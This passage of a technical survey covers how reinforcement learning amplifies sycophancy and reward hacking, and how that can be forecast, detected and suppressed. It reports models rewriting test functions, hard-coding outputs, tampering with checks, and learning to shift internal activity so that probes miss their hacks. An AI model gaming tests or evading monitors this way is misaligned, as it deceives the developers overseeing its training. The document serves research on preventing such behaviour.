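Score attribution gives the same forecast only if the word isn't correlated with anything else the reward favours. For example, if the policy answers correctly 70 percent of the time after "Certainly" and 45 percent after other openings, the bonus is still 0.5, but the predicted rise is 0.24 instead of 0.16.

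Measuring credit before training might predict which way a known behaviour will change, predict when it will take over, or reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought of. Experiments provide good evidence for predicting direction, narrower evidence for predicting timing, and almost none for discovering new behaviours.

### The direction of a known behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) applied the covariance law to agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models against a reward model learned from human preferences and often makes them more sycophantic. Under light optimisation, a model will agree more often with a given false belief if responses that agree with it have a higher average reward than responses that correct it.

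Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that 20 percent of responses agree with the user, and that a tenth of those score 3 and the rest score 0. The other 80 percent correct the user and always score 0.5. Agreement has the lower average, 0.3, and at $\beta=5$ it becomes slightly rarer, falling to 19.7 percent. At $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 79 percent, because the exponential weights the few responses that score 3 far more heavily than the others. An exploit that only occasionally succeeds could become more common in the same way, even if its covariance with reward is negative before training.

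Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in average reward back to the human comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, this difference has the same sign as the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. A majority for agreement in most pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model favours agreement. If raters prefer agreement 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.09 and the reward model will favour correction.

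The experiments used factual questions with a user's mistake added, either as a tentative wrong answer or as a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, the model generated 128 responses, half with instructions to endorse the mistake and half with instructions to correct it. Public reward models then scored all the responses. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

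Shapira and colleagues then sampled $N$ ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As predicted, sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is an easy test, since selecting responses by a reward will usually favour whatever that reward scores higher, but it does show that the difference carried over from responses written on instruction to ordinary ones. They did not train a new policy. An existing model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its predecessor across all prompts combined, which fits the theory but does not test it prompt by prompt.

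The theory also gives the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from becoming more frequent. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones, the penalty is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. For "Certainly", the formula gives exactly 0.5, which equals the hidden bonus. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects the behaviour, even after the policy has learned to get around the penalty.

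A stricter test comes from robotics, where the reward scores an attempt at a task instead of a response. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies in simulation against reward models that score attempts from camera images. In one task the robot had to open the middle drawer, and opening the upper drawer instead counted as a wrong-drawer failure. Across five training runs against a reward model called Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's own record of whether the task was done, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

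Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 it gave successes. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures accomplished little and scored low. The covariance law compares an outcome's score with this overall average. Training turned aimless failures into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. An auditor of a language model could miss this problem by checking only that an honest solution outscores an exploit, because the exploit will still spread if it outscores the average response.

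The resulting check takes one round of attempts by the untrained policy, between 120 and 512 in these studies, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Someone labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the average rewards. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all nine. They had made seven of the predictions before training. These are five of the nine, including two with a repaired reward that scores each attempt after the simulator has put back any object the instruction didn't name:

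| Task and reward | Average reward of wrong-object failures | Average reward of competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | More | 14, 25 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | More | 14, 26 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No more | 14, 16 |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | More | 20, 69 |
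| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No more | 20, 0 |

The first prediction in the table is one of the two made after training. The drawer results also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24 percent of trials after Robometer training, 10 percent after training on the simulator's record, and 8 percent before either kind of training.

The check depends on comparing the right attempts. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so it was compared with all of them. In the stacking task, the robot had to place a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube beside it. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, and Luo and colleagues predicted that training would amplify the error only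 when the decoy was there. Training did amplify the error in that arrangement, and it eliminated the error in the other two. An auditor who didn't know how the policy chose a cube could have compared the wrong attempts.

In further experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot, a setup closer to the theory's assumptions. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, the difference between the average reward of wrong-drawer failures and that of all attempts correlated at 0.80 with the later change in those failures. A standard measure of how well Robometer separates successes from wrong-drawer failures correlated at only 0.10. Luo and colleagues also applied the full exponential formula to 26 settings across both tasks and obtained a higher rank correlation, 0.89. However, they set the formula's strength to match the reward each run eventually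 reached, so that figure relies partly on the results of training.

### How fast a behaviour grows

The covariance law describes the best policy under a KL penalty, but not how a policy changes during training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers those changes. Beam is an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, and the company wanted to forecast which habits reinforcement learning would strengthen, using only the model from before that training.

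Its equation comes from population genetics, where a trait spreads according to how common it already is and how much it helps. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of the responses in a GRPO group, and that its rewards lie $d$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Its average advantage is $(1-p)d$, and that of the alternatives is $-pd$. Each response pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its advantage, so the total push is $p(1-p)d$ on the behaviour and the opposite on the alternatives. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour change by the difference:

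$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,d\,p(1-p),$$

where $c$ depends on the training recipe. This is a form of the *replicator equation*. Behaviours with positive $d$ grow, those with negative $d$ shrink, and those with $d$ near zero stay at their starting frequency.

The equation and the covariance law differ on rare behaviours. Under the best policy, a bonus multiplies the odds of a rare word and a common word by the same factor, but in actual training the rare word gets a weaker push. With $d$ held constant, a word that starts at 1 percent takes about 17 times as long to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 20 percent. An incentive can therefore be as strong as the one behind "Certainly" and have no visible effect for most of a run.

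Reflection AI measured the starting frequency and reward advantage from a few dozen groups of scored responses. It fitted $c$ on one completed run and reused it for the others. It also used a related equation to forecast how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and these forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the best reward the model could already reach in several attempts, correlated at 0.46.

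The company reports that the equation correctly predicted whether training would amplify or suppress unwanted habits under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against template-like structure and unnecessary formatting. The correlation of 0.79 is for gains in reward, though, and for habits the company reports only that the equation predicted the direction of change. Measuring a habit's frequency also required a grader that could recognise it.

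In the same project, Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples for conversation to make it shorter and less formulaic. The resulting model scored no better than its predecessor at the start of reinforcement learning, but it improved much faster under an identical recipe. The starting score didn't measure whatever caused this difference, so it can be a poor guide to how quickly a model will learn.

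### When an exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied whether the onset of reward hacking can be predicted before a training run starts, using 325 runs on programming problems. It defines *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses contain a hack.

The training had two deliberate flaws. In the main one, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but never showed the function. A policy could write its own version, and the scorer would run that. In the other, the scorer accepted any program that gave the right output for the examples printed in the problem, so a policy could write those outputs into its code. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiles plus 3 for passing either the hidden tests or the flawed check, so a successful exploit earned as much as an honest solution.

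Policies that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. One policy with a higher initial hacking rate took much longer to reach it than a policy with a lower rate. Even with the same starting policy, changing only the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem moved the onset a lot.

The covariance law helps to explain this, because the exploit's advantage depends on how well the policy's other responses score. If those responses all compile and 20 percent of them pass the tests, an exploit scores $0.8\times3=2.4$ more than their average. If 80 percent pass, the difference is 0.6. Training on problems in order of increasing difficulty led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when honest solutions are rare and compete little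 with the exploit.

Sampling more responses per problem could also make the policy start learning an exploit earlier, because training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has sampled it. If one response in a thousand contains the exploit, a group of 16 includes it 1.6 percent of the time and a group of 64 includes it 6.2 percent of the time.

SimHack simulates training without a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each step, it takes the problems the recipe prescribes, draws outcomes from those probabilities and gives each one an advantage as GRPO would. It then updates the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the batch. The sizes of these effects come from fitting the simulator to real training runs.

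The main test used ten reference runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with the same recipe, to predict eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers compared the simulator with a costly alternative, five real runs of the target recipe, and judged both against five other real runs:

| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
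| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The real runs did worse because the onset varies so much by chance that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. For one of the eight recipes, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached the onset and each was counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 26.9 percent for the real runs and 12.9 percent for the other method.

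Deng and colleagues also used the simulator's forecasts to select four problem orders from various ones they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, though one of the standard orders deliberately put the most hackable problems first. The share of correct solutions without hacking, measured before hacking began, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

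These results are strong evidence that timing is predictable under certain conditions. The auditor needs reference runs with the same flaw and problems, which took about 133 GPU-hours here, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities for the main flaw required 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in all. The auditor also needs a detector that labels every hack. For the main flaw, the detector checked whether the policy's own `run_tests()` would accept a useless program or reject a correct one, and its designers could write it only because they had created the flaw themselves.

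### Why forecasts fail

Behaviours missing from the first samples are the most obvious problem, because their measured covariance is zero. Suppose an exploit appears once in a million responses and earns a bonus of 0.5. At $\beta=0.04$, the best policy would use it in 21 percent of responses. An audit of 10,000 responses would have a 1 percent chance of containing an example. Training for Beam generated more than 100 million responses, which at the same rate would include about a hundred examples.

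Reflection AI had the same problem with a behaviour it wanted. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an admission of ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. But admissions of ignorance were so rare at the start that the reward had little to reinforce. The company first had to fine-tune the model on examples, two thirds of which were admissions of ignorance. Reinforcement learning then reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same. Bhalla and colleagues also needed examples of their planted goblin habit before preference training could strengthen it.

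Forecasts can also go out of date. For a fixed reward, the slope of a feature's frequency as $1/\beta$ grows is always the covariance under the *current* policy:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g,r).$$

The covariance measured before training predicts only the first training step. An exploit that scores 2.4 higher than the alternatives loses most of that advantage as honest solutions improve. A reward model may also start making errors on text unlike anything the original policy wrote. Measuring the covariance again at each checkpoint would catch many of these changes.

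In Beam's conversational training, the first version of the recipe improved the model and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit its reward model. Human preferences also shifted as the model improved. Raters' overall judgement of early versions depended most on whether a response covered everything in the request. With later versions, coverage mattered less and staying on the subject mattered more. A reward model fitted to the early judgements would have kept giving coverage the most weight after it was no longer the main weakness. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks and used them to recalibrate its graders.

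Habits can spread to prompts where they earn no reward. The covariance law treats each prompt separately and predicts no change where the feature and the reward are unrelated, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Some of Beam's training tasks involved a simulated user who withheld details until asked. The model learned to ask for them, but it also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI reduced these questions by adding a penalty for them. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins similarly spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

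SimHack can represent this kind of spread because it learns from the reference runs how outcomes on one problem affect the others. For each problem, it estimates how strongly a hack there encourages hacks elsewhere. In the environment with visible examples, most responses that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong programs. Programs with hard-coded expected outputs were much rarer but eventually dominated training, so a list of the most common flaws in the first samples would have pointed to the wrong behaviour. Responses to the three problems with the strongest estimated influence included hard-coded outputs.

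### Behaviours that nobody has named

To forecast how often a feature will appear, an auditor must first describe it, for example as sycophantic answers, wrong drawers or rewritten tests. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could instead preview the whole trained policy and read its outputs.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, construct such previews from policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. Each policy $\pi_k$ must start from the same reference policy and use the same KL penalty. At the optimum, its log-ratio to the reference recovers its reward $r_k$, so if the new reward is a weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k r_k$, the new best policy is

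$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

The method finds the weights by scoring a small set of responses with the new reward and fitting those scores by linear regression on either the old rewards or the old policies' log-ratios. It then generates text by combining the next-token predictions of all the policies, which approximates the formula without further training.

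For rewards that were weighted sums, the previews closely matched the results of training. On mathematics problems with a reward for correctness and length, the previews came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single older policy was off by up to 10 points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length.

New rewards that are not weighted sums of the old ones are harder to preview. Hamidieh and colleagues judged in advance whether to trust a preview by its *coverage*, the share of the variation in the new reward that the old policies' log-ratios explain on held-out responses. They usually treated a reward as covered if this share was above 0.3. They counted a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Three of the 23 covered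 predictions failed, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones.

A preview with high coverage can still miss a small hidden incentive. Suppose the only existing policy in the "Certainly" example was trained to give right answers. Correctness contributes 0.25 to the variance of the flawed reward and the bonus contributes 0.04, so coverage is $0.25/0.29$, or 86 percent. The preview would look trustworthy and would show more right answers, but it would leave "Certainly" at 20 percent, while real training doubled it. The auditor should check which words or features go with the 14 percent of the variance that the regression didn't explain.

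Hamidieh and colleagues consider side effects the most useful thing to preview, but they haven't tested whether the method predicts unintended ones, such as rare failures missing from the scored responses. The language models in these experiments were also small, most with 0.6 billion parameters.

None of the tests described here based its forecasts on the credit of individual tokens. They used the rewards and labels of whole responses or, in PoEM, regressions on such rewards. A direct test would measure each token's credit before training, record which tokens should become more common, and then train the policy to check. *CriticHack* comes closest because it makes predictions in advance and tests them with full training runs, but it starts from labelled kinds of robot failure.

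A convincing version of this experiment would hide bonuses for several words of different frequencies in a reward and give the maps to analysts who don't know which words earn them. The analysts could use the token-level formula to turn value credit into forecasts. The experiment would need several training runs with the bonuses and several without them, since even runs of the same recipe vary widely. The maps would also have to outperform a simpler method. For any word that appears often enough, the covariance can be calculated from the word's frequency and the average rewards with and without it, without assigning credit to individual tokens.

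## Detecting and redirecting wrong credit early in training

A forecast based on the untrained policy's samples will miss any exploit absent from them, but an exploit has to appear in some responses before it can take over. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, followed a case in which a policy could earn the full reward on programming problems by tampering with the tests. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did this, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of responses. The exploit took over after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and the trained model used it in 79 percent of test responses. In between, batches contain both exploits and honest solutions that score well, so developers need something other than the reward to tell them apart.

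### Grouping responses by their gradients

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compare the updates that different responses would cause. They suspected that a model computes its answer differently when it exploits a flaw, even if its written reasoning looks sound, and that the gradient would reflect this. Their method starts with the gradient of a response's log-probability:

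$$\tilde g(x,y) = \nabla_\phi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the response therefore adds to the update the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients, multiplied by a single number. This sum gives the direction in which the response pushes the policy.

The parameters $\phi$ belong to adapters, small matrices that the researchers add to five layers of the frozen network. They choose the layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the previous layer. A fixed random matrix compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Dividing the compressed gradient by its length leaves only its direction, which is the response's *gradient fingerprint*.

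K-means, a standard clustering method, splits the fingerprints into two groups around two centres. An expert reads the 16 responses closest to each centre and decides which group looks more honest. In the experiments GPT-5.3 played the expert, without any information about the flaw. With $d_{\text{hack}}$ and $d_{\text{honest}}$ for the squared distances to the two centres, each response gets the score

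$$\frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}+e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}},$$

and a higher score means that it is more likely to be a hack.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For mathematics and programming problems, they hid a hint to the answer in the prompt, then replaced it with a wrong hint to find out whether a response relied on it. A response counted as honest if the model was right with either hint, and as a hack if the model was right only with the correct hint. The test is reasonable, though a wrong hint could also mislead a model that had solved the original problem honestly. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, where a policy can earn the reward by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

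Fingerprints detected hacking better than two other methods, as measured by F1 score, on both logic questions and programming. The first, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and checks how early the model can give the accepted answer. The second uses a language model to read each response and look for signs of hacking. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of all hacking cases that are found, and a perfect detector scores 1. On logic questions, fingerprints scored about 0.8, TRACE about 0.6 and the language model about 0.4. On programming, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1.

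The mathematics task, based on a dataset called BigMath, shows how detection changes during training. In the early steps, TRACE scored at most 0.53 and the reading model at most 0.43. These are the scores from clustering fingerprints, hidden states from the same layers, and embeddings of the text:

| Training step | Fingerprints | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
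| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, 92 percent of the responses were hacks, and K-means tends to form groups of similar size. If it split 100 such responses into two equal groups, the "honest" group would contain at most 8 honest responses and at least 42 hacks. Wang and colleagues consider this late failure less important because the exploit is hard to miss by then. But the mix of responses is just as unbalanced when an exploit appears in only one response out of a hundred. Their tests covered only checkpoints at which hacking was already present, so they showed that fingerprints work for an exploit that is spreading, but not that they work for its first occurrences.

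The labels are also rough. On programming, GPT-5.3 labeled at least 94 percent of the responses it read from the better group as honest, while the hint swap put the honest share at 55 to 59 percent. GPT-5.3 still picked the right group because only about 9 percent of the other group's responses were honest. Computing a fingerprint took an average of 2.8 minutes per response, so checking every response in a long training run would be slow.

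### A direction without a location

A fingerprint adds up the gradients of all tokens, so it can't show which token earned the reward. It suits exploits that change how the model works through a whole problem. It would be poor at detecting credit for opening with "Certainly", because that word contributes only one term to a sum of hundreds or thousands. The method separates responses into two groups without using the reward, so a reader has to decide whether one group is a problem. An auditor could then measure value credit or score attribution on a few responses from the suspicious group to find the tokens responsible.

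Gradients of whole responses can also mislead. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a behaviour in GRPO training and tested whether gradients could identify the responses that had taught it. The gradients did not reliably beat two simple controls, gradient size and text fluency, and two runs with identical settings gave opposite results. The study recommends scoring the stretches of text that carry a behaviour instead. Wang and colleagues have an easier task, because they only look for responses that resemble each other at one checkpoint, and they remove gradient size from the comparison. Even so, an auditor should repeat the clustering in a second training run before relying on it.

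### Dropping the flagged responses

The simplest use of a flag is to keep the response out of training. Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled new responses and kept those with accepted answers. They then removed the likely hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. These are the accuracies in percent, counting only answers that didn't depend on the hint in the first two tasks:

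| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts without hints | 48.4 | 36.5 | |
| Flawed task, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Flawed task, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Then random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Then selection by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Then selection by fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

Fingerprints gave the best result on all three tasks, but on mathematics, stopping training early alone preserved 24.8 of the 31.4 points that separate the last row from training without intervention.

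Other filters estimate how a response will affect later behaviour. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) compares each response's gradient with the gradient on a trusted validation set. It uses PPO because in GRPO every advantage depends on the whole group, so removing one response changes the weights of the others. *RL-IF* (2026) derives an estimate that also includes a response's effect on what the policy samples later. Its practical version omits this effect, but filtering with that version still improved training, including in a test on reducing toxic text.

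Filtering may have to begin before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment where a model can either solve a number puzzle or alter the files that check the answer. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit this option. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which contained exploits. Several of these models learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up using it more than 96 percent of the time. The examples had already passed the usual filter, which keeps anything that earns the reward, including successful exploits.

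### How accurate a detector has to be

*Steering RL Training* tested two ways of using a detector during reinforcement learning. Screening drops flagged responses from the update, while a penalty lowers their reward by the amount given for a correct solution. With a perfect detector, the final hacking rate was 0.9 percent under screening and about zero under the penalty. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Screening did slightly worse because some correct solutions also tampered with the tests but did not count as hacks, so training continued to reinforce tampering.

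An imperfect detector can leave the exploit profitable. In the follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, code earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty is 3. Suppose that the detector is right about any response with probability $a$, that its errors are random, and that an honest attempt always compiles and succeeds with probability $s$. The average rewards are then

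$$\text{hack: } 3.5-3a, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+3s-3(1-a).$$

Wong and colleagues calculate that with $a=0.9$ and $s=0.35$, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. The two rewards are equal when $a = 1-s/2$. When the policy solves 20 percent of problems, roughly where their training began, the detector has to be right more than 90 percent of the time for an honest attempt to earn more than a hack. When the policy solves 49 percent, an accuracy a little over 75 percent is enough. This may be why a penalty based on a 90-percent-accurate detector failed in one of the benchmark's three runs.

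The success rate also matters without a detector, because an exploit's advantage over honest solutions shrinks as those solutions improve, as in SimHack. Wong and colleagues raised the initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent by mixing in easier problems. The share of unmonitored runs that learned the exploit then fell from 100 to 60 percent, and the exploit appeared about 70 steps later.

Real detectors miss particular kinds of hack, and a policy can learn to produce those, so $a$ falls during training. Random errors can't be exploited this way because the policy can't learn to predict them. Wong and colleagues tested two real detectors, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the policy's hidden states) and a language model acting as a judge, and ran each setting ten times. With a penalty based on either detector, most runs still learned the exploit. Simulated detectors with random errors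 and accuracies of 70 or 90 percent did as well or better, even where the real detector had been more accurate before training. Among judges with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones lost less accuracy.

In earlier work on the benchmark, a penalty based on a probe eliminated hacking even though the probe was only about 80 percent accurate during training. That probe was trained on examples of the same exploit, whereas the probe that failed in the follow-up was trained on other data. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on outputs from their own hacked runs, and it suppressed the exploit well. Catching an exploit early is useful partly because it provides examples for training such probes.

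The two studies support different ways of applying a detector. In the benchmark, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the detector is a probe, because penalties, unlike screening, taught the policy to change its internal activity so that the probe missed hacks. Neither method is safe by default, because screening can shrink a batch so much that the few remaining hacks dominate it, and 40 percent of runs under the strongest penalties ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

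False alarms also damage learning. If the detector wrongly flags a correct solution, a penalty cuts its reward from 3.5 to 0.5, and GRPO lowers the advantage of every token, including the good code. In the benchmark, the detector's accuracy during training correlated with the final success rate on honest problems at 0.75 under penalties and 0.83 under screening. *Steering RL Training* suggests that penalties on individual tokens might cause less damage, but it didn't test them. A reliable credit map could let developers penalise only the tampering.

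### Storing the exploit in removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave the wrong credit in place and control which parameters learn from it. They add two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to remove after training. Responses that the detector doesn't flag update both adapters. Flagged responses update only the removable one, at double strength, so that the total update to the policy stays about the same size. Because the detector never changes the reward, the policy gains nothing by evading it. The researchers switch off the removable adapter for part of the training, usually on a task without the flaw, so that the model still works after the adapter is removed.

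One of their small experiments closely resembles the "Certainly" example. A 135-million-parameter model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned 1 for a correct answer. On some questions it also earned 0.1 for each of four words, among them "actually" and "indeed". The detector recognised every rewarded word except "indeed". Without intervention, the model used both "actually" and "indeed" often. When flagged responses were penalised, it switched to "indeed" and used it consistently. Across six such environments, routing reduced hacking more than any other method tested, including forms of hacking that the detector couldn't recognise.

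The larger test used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Khalifa and colleagues' environment, with a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of exploit. A penalty eliminated that kind, but the model then used another in about 26 percent of responses. With routing, up to 38 percent of responses contained the detectable exploit while both adapters were active. After the researchers removed one adapter, the model hacked in 1.6 percent of responses, compared with 4.7 percent before training. Its solve rate on a version of the environment without the flaw was also about 16 percentage points higher.

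GRPO's relative rewards help explain why the other exploits never spread. If the policy already gets the full reward through the detectable exploit, a second exploit scores no better than the rest of the group and gets no positive advantage. Ward and colleagues point out that this can't explain all their results, because in some of the small environments the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, and removing the adapter still eliminated them.

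Routing may remove useful skills along with the adapter, and the final model often performed worse on the intended task than a penalised one. Routing also depends on the detected hacks having enough in common with the undetected ones. In one environment, swapping which words the detector recognised left the final model hacking about 60 percent of the time. Ward and colleagues also deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail. When only half of the prompts in the larger test allowed hacking, the inoculation prompting described earlier worked as well as routing.

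### Why each repair calls for another audit

Developers can also correct the reward itself, which makes a detector unnecessary. But removing one unintended incentive can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. These are the averages over four runs without the penalty and four with the strongest one:

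| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Trivia accuracy might also have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact.

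The covariance law explains how a length penalty reaches other features. If the penalty is $c$ per token and $n$ is the length, it changes the frequency of any feature $g$ by about

$$-\frac{c}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,n).$$

Suppose that half of the responses contain a ten-token expression of doubt and that all responses are otherwise the same length. The covariance between expressing doubt and response length is then 2.5. With $c=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$, the share of responses that express doubt falls by 5 percentage points, although nobody meant to discourage it.

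A repair can also uncover an incentive that a stronger one had kept in check. Suppose the reward adds 0.5 for opening with "Certainly" and 0.4 for "Of course". At $\beta=0.1$, the openings have these frequencies in percent:

| Policy | "Certainly" | "Of course" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Best policy for the original reward | 83 | 15 | 2 |
| Best policy without the bonus for "Certainly" | 3 | 86 | 11 |

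In the policy trained on the original reward, "Of course" has a value credit of −0.075 because it earns less than the usual opening, so an auditor would see no reason to worry about it. Once the developers remove the bonus for "Certainly", "Of course" has a value credit of +0.34 in the same policy. Value credit depends on the alternatives, so a credit map made before the repair no longer applies. Score attribution would have shown the 0.4 for "Of course" from the start, but only to an auditor who tested that opening.

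Testing the repaired reward on a fixed set of responses isn't enough to show that the repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can give identical results on such a set, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the rewards and the test set the same and changes only the reference policy, which determines what training will amplify. In practice, one published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and reward across a benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four leading reward models then tended to score shorter ones higher, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

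Developers can tell the three outcomes apart by comparing the policies that the original and repaired rewards produce. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with a short training run, or by selecting the best of several samples, using at least two reference policies. After each repair, developers should measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one the repair targeted. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it.
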